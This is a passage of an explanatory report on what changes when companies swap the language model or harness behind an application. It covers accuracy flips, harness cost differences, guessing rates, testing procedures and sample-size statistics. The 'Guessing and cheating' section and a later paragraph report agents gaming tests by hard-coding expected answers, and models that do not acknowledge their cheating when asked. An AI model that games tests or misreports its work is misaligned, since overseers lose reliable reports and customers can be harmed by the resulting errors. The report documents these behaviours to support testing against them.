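| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | 43% to 48% | 44% to 53% | 4.8% |
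| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 45% to 47% | 52% to 51% | 2.3% |

The rates must be shares of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct ones. GPT-4o Mini was correct at most 60% of the time, so getting 28% of those judgements wrong would have lowered accuracy by at most about 17 points, and accuracy fell by at least 20. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right, which is a worse result than the paper describes.

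Yu and colleagues also tested the upgrade to GPT-5 Mini with a longer prompt, which made the model answer a list of questions about each passage before grading it. With that prompt, the upgrade raised accuracy on the 2019 set from 39% to 45%, although 11.5% of judgements still flipped. The same upgrade could therefore be harmful in one application and helpful in another.

The longer prompt did not always reduce the flip rate. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, it raised the rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small change in one step can alter the final grade.

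Chance can't explain the larger figures. In three repeat runs of the Gemini models, average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. Some of the 2.3% for the smallest upgrade could still be noise, since individual results can change even when the average stays steady.

Most of the new errors would also have been hard to notice. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the failures of the Gemini Flash models and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. With the short prompt, fewer than 5% of failures were formatting errors, which code can catch. In the largest group, 31%, the model gave too much weight to one word or detail. With the longer prompt, the model reasoned soundly in 18% of failures but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. If Acme replaced the judge that marks Eva's replies, Eva's score could likewise move by 20 points even if Eva hadn't changed.

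Sheng and Lu found flips in upgrades that were clearly improvements. They tested small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points across five updates. The old models solved 43 to 125 HumanEval problems, but each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. One flip on a different test involved a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each to 15 students who pay $15. The old model correctly calculated the week's income as $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, the result of counting five weekday classes in total instead of 25.

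Flips on multiple-choice questions occurred mostly where the old model's confidence had been low, so engineers would know where to look. On HumanEval, the old model's confidence predicted flips little better than chance for most updates, so engineers would have to rerun the cases to find out which ones broke.

Formats can change between versions too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that in a small manual test of Claude models, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Functions for database queries and logins were stable across versions. But one database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, even though the model hadn't changed, so a single run before and after a swap is weak evidence of the swap's effect.

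### The same model in a different harness

FrontierHarness compares harnesses for coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Runta, which sells the computing environment used for the tests, published the results in September 2026. It tested one model, Kimi K3, in 12 configurations of nine harnesses. Each configuration ran 30 tasks, for 360 trials in total, so one task changes a configuration's pass rate by 3.3 points.

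Pass rates ranged from 50.0% (15 of 30 tasks) for OpenCode and Hermes to 66.7% (20 of 30) for Codex. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Even if Codex solved every task that OpenCode solved plus five more, two equally good harnesses that disagreed on five tasks would split them 5–0 in one direction or the other about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). The gap is also the widest among 66 possible pairs of configurations, so luck probably accounts for part of it.

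The differences in cost are much larger. The median cost per task ranged from $1.05 with Exo Harness to $18.34 with Claude Code. DSH Creator, a configuration of DeepSeek's harness, had the same 63.3% pass rate as Claude Code, but its median cost was $3.28. Dai (2026), who announced the results, reports that on one hard task that both harnesses completed, Pi took 90 turns and $2.50, while Claude Code took 381 turns and $64.36.

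The website calls the $18.34 a median cost per task, but Dai calls it a cost per pass, so it is unclear exactly what it measures. A separate list on the website gives the median cost of successful tasks alone, which is $0.29 for Claude Code and $0.12 for DSH Creator. Claude Code is the most expensive on both lists, but it costs 5.6 times as much as DSH Creator on the first and 2.4 times as much on the second.

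Caching is probably part of the reason. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* reports that open models running in Claude Code through OpenRouter make little use of cached text, which raises their cost. In FrontierHarness's successful runs, 68% of input typically came from the cache for Claude Code and 88% for Codex, so about 32% of Claude Code's input was billed at full price, compared with 12% of Codex's. But the cheapest configuration, Exo Harness, got only 70% of its input from the cache, so caching can't be the whole explanation.

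Another test of Kimi K3 produced a very different ranking. Dash (2026), in *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, ran the model in eight harnesses on 25 office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets. Composio published the test and supplied the tools that connected the agents to those applications. Oh My Pi, which was in the lower half of FrontierHarness, had the highest success rate at 88%, while Codex, which ranked first in FrontierHarness, had the lowest at 68%. Claude Code was again the most expensive, at $1.96 per success compared with $0.46 for Hermes.

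All eight harnesses passed the same 12 tasks and failed the same three, so the choice of harness mattered on the other ten. In one of those, the agent had to count new subscriptions over ten quarters. With Kimi Code, it stopped after five tool calls and reported 222, but the correct total was 354. With Hermes, it made 27 calls and passed.

In other tests, too, the harness usually affected cost more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference in pass rates was clearly more than chance. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% on a coding test with Moonshot's harness and 67.3% with another harness, mini-SWE-agent, according to Moonshot's own results, as listed by SemiAnalysis.

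A company that keeps its harness and changes the model needs to know whether some harnesses suit particular models. Dai attributes much of the FrontierHarness result to fit between harness and model, but a test with one model can't separate fit from the quality of the harness. Vats and Golev found that each harness failed in its own way with both of their models, which suggests that the failures came from the harness itself. The research institute imec found some evidence of fit. On 64 tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex used 2.1 million output tokens and Claude Code used 4.0 million. With Qwen3.8-27B, Codex used 3.3 million and Claude Code used 3.7 million. Switching from Qwen to GLM would therefore have cut output tokens by more than a third in Codex but increased them slightly in Claude Code.

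A model's success can also depend on the harness, especially when a task requires remembering what happened earlier. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's stored reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The whole test cost $19,000 in the adapted harness and $26,000 in the standard one.

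OpenAI publicised the higher figure, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. In November, there was still a gap with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A company that chose the model for its 100% score but kept a harness that discards stored reasoning might get a result closer to 70.3%.

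### Guessing and cheating

Two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently on the questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model guesses, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

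Suppose Acme tried all four models on 1,000 customer questions and each answered 800 correctly, for a score of 80%. If the same rates applied to the remaining 200, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 118 wrong answers and Argon would give 8. A customer who reads "I don't know" can phone Acme, but one who reads the wrong figure for their share of a repair bill may not discover the error until after an accident.

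Some companies will go through a change of this kind without choosing it when Google reroutes Argon requests to Carbon. On Acme's 200 questions, the switch would raise the number of wrong answers from 8 to 22. Carbon might make up for this by answering more questions correctly, but to find out, a company would have to count wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately.

Agents can also cheat, which means appearing to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. For example, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the answers expected by automated tests into a program instead of making the program calculate them. Gray Swan, a security start-up, published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

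| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan ran these scenarios as safety tests, so the rates in ordinary work could be much lower. But the models differed far more in these tests than they do in the accuracy scores that usually guide a choice of model. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in these tests and the highest guessing rate of the four models above, so a company that switched to it from Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 could get less cheating but more guessing.

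A more capable model does not necessarily cheat less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models on cybersecurity tasks and concluded that how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability", substantially affects its cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Some differences in conduct are smaller. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compares how often agents still followed their instructions after being pressured. The rates were 97.1% with Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. Even so, switching from Gemma to GLM would roughly double the failure rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

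A swap can therefore make an application less safe even if its accuracy stays the same or improves, because companies decide how closely to check a new model's work based on their experience with the old one. Suppose Acme lets an agent edit Eva's pricing code and releases each change that passes the tests. With a model that almost never cheats, this may work well for a year. A new model that cheats more could hard-code the correct price for each test customer, pass every test and misprice everyone else's policy. Acme's figures might then show the new model outperforming the old one.

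Asking the agent what it did would not reliably expose the problem. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks these models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

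## How do companies prepare for a swap, and does it help?

GitLab, which makes software for storing, testing and releasing code, publishes the procedure its engineers follow when they replace a model. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* allows one to two weeks for a simple upgrade from the same provider, such as from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7, and one to two months for a complex change, such as adding a new provider or adopting a version that breaks existing code. These are planning estimates, not records of how long past swaps took. GitLab says it could technically finish some swaps quickly but usually plans for longer to test properly and release in stages. Some of the weeks that VentureBeat's respondents reported may also have come from deliberate caution.

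### A careful swap, step by step

The table sets out a careful swap for Eva, supposing that Acme had put a gateway between the chatbot and the model providers.

| Step | What Acme's engineers do | How a gateway can help |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the current version | Record the exact model, settings, prompts and code in use | Keeps model names and settings in one place |
| Build an evaluation set | Collect real questions and decide what counts as a correct answer | Supplies logs of past requests |
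| Compare the models | Run both on every case | Sends the same case to either model |
| Repair the application | Rewrite prompts, tool descriptions and code | Translates between request formats |
| Run in the background | Give the new model copies of live requests and hide its answers | Copies the requests |
| Move a few users | Let the new model answer a small share of customers | Splits the traffic |
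| Keep a way back | Keep the old model, prompts and code ready to use | Sends traffic back to the old model |

The first step gives the comparison a stable baseline. If the old model, its settings or its prompts change halfway through, nobody can tell which change moved the score. When Uber measured its savings on AI agents that write and review code, it held one model fixed to isolate the effect of its own improvements, because behaviour shifts with every upgrade (Medisetty, 2026, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*).

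Running the new model in the background, often called shadow testing, exposes it to questions that nobody thought to put in the evaluation set. It can reveal refusals, slow replies and output that the code can't read before customers see them. GitLab's procedure skips this step, going straight from evaluation to a small share of users.

Shadow testing is harder for applications that take actions. If the old model refunds a customer and the hidden model calls the same tool, the customer gets two refunds, so engineers have to block such calls or return made-up results. Shadow testing also works poorly for long conversations. If the hidden model's reply includes a question about the car's mileage, the customer never sees or answers it.

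GitLab then uses a feature flag, a setting that turns the new model on for only some users. Engineers start with a small percentage, watch the results and gradually raise it. If something goes wrong, they switch the flag off. Adding the flag requires a new release of GitLab's software, so it may have to wait for the release schedule.

This stage can take a long time even when it takes little work. Suppose 2% of Eva's conversations end in a complaint and the new model would raise that to 3%. If nearly all conversations stayed on the old model, Acme would need about 2,400 on the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If Eva has 1,000 conversations a day and 5% go to the new model, that takes about seven weeks. An equal split would take about eight days, but half of Acme's customers would be using a model that might be worse.

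A company can return to the old model only while the provider still offers it. When a provider announces a retirement, GitLab aims to finish the replacement at least two to four weeks before the cutoff. With Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days, that leaves 32 to 46 days for the whole swap.

Some companies also keep a fallback for outages. T-Mobile told Fierce Network, a telecoms news outlet, that it relies on redundancy and fallback strategies and can sometimes switch to models in the cloud. The article, *T-Mobile says open AI models aren't just about cost*, also reports that T-Mobile uses premium models where customers need fast, reliable service and smaller or open models for repetitive internal work. A fallback model needs the same testing as a permanent replacement, because there is no time to repair prompts during an outage.

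### What a gateway leaves for engineers to do

GitLab runs its own gateway, and its procedure divides a swap into eight kinds of task. The gateway team adds the new model's configuration and checks that the model works with the infrastructure. The teams that own each feature adjust prompts, run evaluations, add feature flags, plan the release, update documentation and monitor the results. The gateway team can do its part once for the whole company, but every feature has its own prompts to check.

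A gateway can also save work on security. Uber built one that replaces personal information in requests before they reach an outside provider and restores it in the responses. It also controls access and keeps audit logs. Engineers can put a new model behind the gateway without rebuilding these protections for each application.

Managed hosting removes a different delay. Salesforce, a business software company, used to take six to eight weeks to bring a new model into service. It cut this to one or two weeks by moving to an Amazon service that runs the models Salesforce uploads, so its engineers no longer have to set up and tune the machines. This saving is in infrastructure work for models that a company hosts itself. It doesn't apply to Acme, which buys access to a model that Anthropic already runs.

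### Building the evaluation set

Airbnb had trouble improving its language models because its team could not quickly tell whether a change helped or did harm, according to ByteByteGo's *Airbnb’s Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (2026). Airbnb responded with more reliable evaluations, smaller model updates and tests of the complete production system. Airbnb was updating its models rather than swapping them, but a team that swaps models also has to find out what broke before it can start repairs.

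Published test scores are a poor substitute for testing a model on a company's own cases. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, found that public coding tests did not represent its code, which spans more than ten programming languages. Solutions to public tests also leak into models' training data. Databricks instead built a test from its own past code changes. It also used its gateway's logs to see what engineers ask of coding agents. It rated about a quarter of the tasks low in complexity and about 60% medium, so a test made up of the hardest problems would have revealed little about most of this work.

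Collecting test cases is easier than deciding which ones to keep and what the right answers are. DoorDash, the delivery company, built a test for AI systems that review code. The company started with about 1,000 past code changes and reports results on 105 valid cases. Some of the changes contain almost no real problems, so a reviewer that raises false alarms loses marks. A model grades the results, and engineers inspect evidence by hand to keep its grades accurate. For Eva, settling the correct answers to 1,000 questions would take a claims specialist 50 hours at three minutes per question.

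The work is lighter when the application has a narrow purpose. In *Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring*, Butts (2026) set out to learn whether a cheaper open-weight model could replace Gemini in a chatbot about AC Transit's bus performance. The chatbot chooses from a few read-only tools, then gives a short answer, sometimes with a map or chart. Butts considers it well suited to a small evaluation because visitors ask a limited range of questions.

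A company can also reuse its evaluation set for the next swap, so the first swap takes the most work. Uber has done the most to maintain such a set. It runs tests based on real work every week and keeps them up to date, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

### How many test cases are enough?

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the new model fixed 70 cases and broke 50, which raised accuracy from 90% to 92%. McNemar's test checks whether such a result could be luck. It ignores the 880 cases on which the two models did equally well or badly and asks whether the other 120 could have split 70–50 if each had been as likely to go one way as the other. The calculation is:

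(70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 400 / 120 = 3.33

The usual cutoff for this number is 3.84, which it would exceed about 5% of the time if neither model were better. The result here is 3.33, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the 1,000 cases don't establish that the new model is an improvement.

If the proportions stayed the same, 1,153 cases would be just enough to reach the 3.84 threshold. But the proportions vary from one sample of questions to another, so Acme can't count on that. If the new model really fixes 7% of cases and breaks 5%, a test with 1,000 cases will detect the improvement less than half the time. Acme needs about 2,350 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

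Small test sets can detect only large differences. At the rate in this example, about 12 cases would change in a set of 105, the size of DoorDash's. The new model would have to fix ten of them and break only two to pass an exact version of the test, a gain of nearly eight percentage points.

If Acme wants the new model because it is cheaper, though, it only has to rule out a serious drop in quality, not show an improvement. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 4.1, so 1,000 cases are plenty for that. Someone should still read the 50 broken cases, since a wrong price and a clumsy greeting count equally in the average.

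Detecting rare but serious errors takes more test cases than any of this suggests. Anthropic's tutorial sets a target of 100% correct quotes. If Eva gets all 300 test quotes right, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases). At 5,000 quotes a month, that would be up to 50 wrong prices a month. Code that compares every price in a reply with the output of `get_quote` would protect customers better than a longer test.

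### Choosing what to switch to

Box tests models and harnesses together to find out which pairs work. Marshall reports that Kus expects the harness to produce "the most severely different results", because the leading models are all very good. Kus also says executives are often wrong to assume that a newer model will give better results. Testing pairs is more thorough than changing the model alone, but it takes many more runs. Four models and three harnesses make 12 pairs, or 12,000 runs on a set of 1,000 cases.

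Uber gives the clearest account of how a company routinely swaps models. It runs each of its specialised agents in a harness that can use any model through a single interface, and tests candidate models on that agent's real work. One of these agents, uReview, checks every proposed code change for bugs. Uber tests models for it on past changes with known bugs, which it graded as easy, medium or hard.

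Uber scores uReview on precision (the share of its reports that are real bugs), recall (the share of real bugs that it reports) and F1, which combines the two. If the code contained 100 bugs and uReview made 80 reports, 60 of them real, precision would be 75%, recall 60% and F1 about 67%. Uber also measures uReview's cost per review, speed and timeout rate.

Uber tested ten configurations and looked for those that no other configuration beat on both cost and F1. Medisetty reports that switching models improved uReview's F1 score and greatly reduced the cost per code change. This shows that a company can swap the model in a working system and get a better result. But Medisetty doesn't say how long the switch took, and uReview serves Uber's own engineers, who can ignore a bad comment more easily than an insurance customer can ignore a wrong price.

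Companies that let software choose the model still have to test. Tetrate co-founder Talwar said the company's Auto Mode is not yet "fully there" in matching models to tasks. Marshall reports that customers try it with a single team first and rely on it by default only if quality holds up and the bill falls.

Keeping the current model is also a reasonable choice. Upwork's Bist said he would probably do so in a production system, but he was comparing it with switching models partway through a task, so he may be willing to upgrade between tasks. A company that mainly wants to cut its bill may not need a new model. With the model held constant, Uber's cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak and its cost per session fell 52%. The savings came from measures such as sending less text with each request, using caching better and setting reasoning effort to medium by default. For comparison,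 upgrading from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 cuts the price per token by 20%.

### Automatic repair of prompts and code

Software can do much of the repair of a prompt. DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford University, lets engineers define a task by its inputs, its outputs and a way of scoring the results. An optimiser then searches for the instructions and examples that score best with a given model. When the model changes, the engineers run the search again.

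GEPA, an optimiser that works with DSPy, has a language model read records of an application's runs, including errors, and propose a better prompt. It tests the proposal and keeps several promising prompts instead of only the one with the best average, because a prompt that does poorly overall may solve a particular kind of case. Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered tools that rewrite prompts for their own models.

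In experiments by Wang and colleagues, automatic rewriting raised o3's scores by 3 to 10 points, but it recovered only about half of what Llama had lost on one test. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how many days of engineering the rewriting would save.

The search itself is cheap. If an optimiser tries 50 prompts on 100 of Eva's cases, with 3,000 input and 300 output tokens per case, each run costs 3.6 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. All 5,000 runs cost $180, which is less than most engineers earn in a day, and having the optimiser write the prompts costs extra.

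But the winning prompt's score will overstate its accuracy. If all 50 prompts had a true accuracy of 90% and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 96% on 100 cases by luck alone. Acme would therefore need to keep some cases out of the optimisation and use them for the final comparison.

An optimiser also improves only what the score measures. If Acme's score counted only correct quotes, the optimiser could drop the rule against mentioning a competitor's products without lowering the score. Automatic repair is therefore most useful to companies that already have a good evaluation set, and it does not reduce the work of building one.

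AI coding agents could take on the repairs outside the prompt. Many of these are tedious but well defined, such as finding every line that reads the first block of a response, removing settings that the new model rejects or moving to a new request format. An agent can make the changes overnight, running the tests and trying again if they fail. At Uber, agents account for more than 70% of proposed code changes, but Medisetty gives no separate figure for adapting applications to new models. Acme would have to keep some test cases hidden from the agent, because it could cheat by writing the expected answers into the code.

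### Applications that pass tests and then fail customers

Testing before release doesn't prevent every failure. VentureBeat's August survey on the reliability of AI agents had 140 respondents. According to Plumb, 61% of those whose organisations test before release said that at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

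The figure makes testing look worse than it is because it counts organisations with at least one failure, and those that release often have more chances to be included. If an organisation made 12 releases a year and each had a 7.5% chance of passing the tests and then failing customers, the chance of at least one such failure would be 61% (1 − 0.925¹²). More than nine in ten of its releases would still have gone well. The survey also covers every kind of change, not only model swaps, and doesn't show how often untested releases fail.

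One reason for these failures is that test scores only imperfectly predict what users do. Spotify's Mårten Schultzberg has studied when a company can rely on those scores alone, without an A/B test. An A/B test gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. This often takes days or weeks, while tests on stored cases take hours, so skipping A/B tests would remove much of the waiting from a swap.

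To do this safely, a company has to know how closely its past test scores matched the results with real users. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that random error makes this link look weaker than it is. In the paper's worked example, the test explains 60% of the variation in real results, but a simple calculation gives only 24%.

Even a link of 60% leaves a considerable risk. Schultzberg assumes that gains in tests and in real use follow a joint normal distribution. On that assumption, if the average change neither helps nor harms, a change whose true test gain is one standard deviation above average has about an 11% chance of harming users. With a link of 24%, the chance would be about 29%, so a company that made the simple calculation would overestimate the danger and might run A/B tests it didn't need.

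Schultzberg's method requires many past changes of the same kind, each with both test scores and results with users. Acme might have this data for 50 changes to Eva's prompt, but a new model can fail in ways that a new line in the prompt does not, so the relationship between scores and results may not hold for model swaps. If Acme has swapped models only three times, it has far too little data to estimate that relationship for swaps alone. For most companies, moving a small share of users to the new model first is a safer way to find out how it performs.

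When VentureBeat asked respondents which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems and 21% chose automated evaluation. The gap between the first two is too small to be statistically meaningful. Human review and monitoring both catch problems that automated tests miss, but review adds time before a release, while monitoring mostly adds work afterward.

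### Does preparation save time?

GitLab, Uber and Box describe how they prepare, but none of them reports how long swaps take with and without an evaluation set, an optimiser or a coding agent. VentureBeat hasn't published a comparison of well-prepared companies with the rest either. Salesforce's before-and-after figure is the closest to such a comparison, but it concerns hosting.

Comparing swap times alone could also be misleading. A company with no tests can change one line, release the new model the same afternoon and report almost no effort, though it may have to fix problems later when customers complain. Another company might spend three weeks testing the same swap thoroughly and find nothing wrong. A fair comparison would have to include the time spent on repairs after release and any harm from failures.

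A survey could provide a first answer. If 60% of prepared companies and 80% of unprepared ones needed a few weeks or more to swap models, VentureBeat would need about 80 companies of each kind that had done a swap to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 340 respondents if 47% of them had swapped a model, as in the October survey. But companies with complicated applications are probably the most likely to build evaluation sets, which could make preparation appear to slow swaps down.

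A company like GitLab could run a better test internally, because many of its feature teams have to move to the same new model at about the same time. It could give a random half of them a prompt optimiser, then compare the hours each team spent and the number of failures customers reported.
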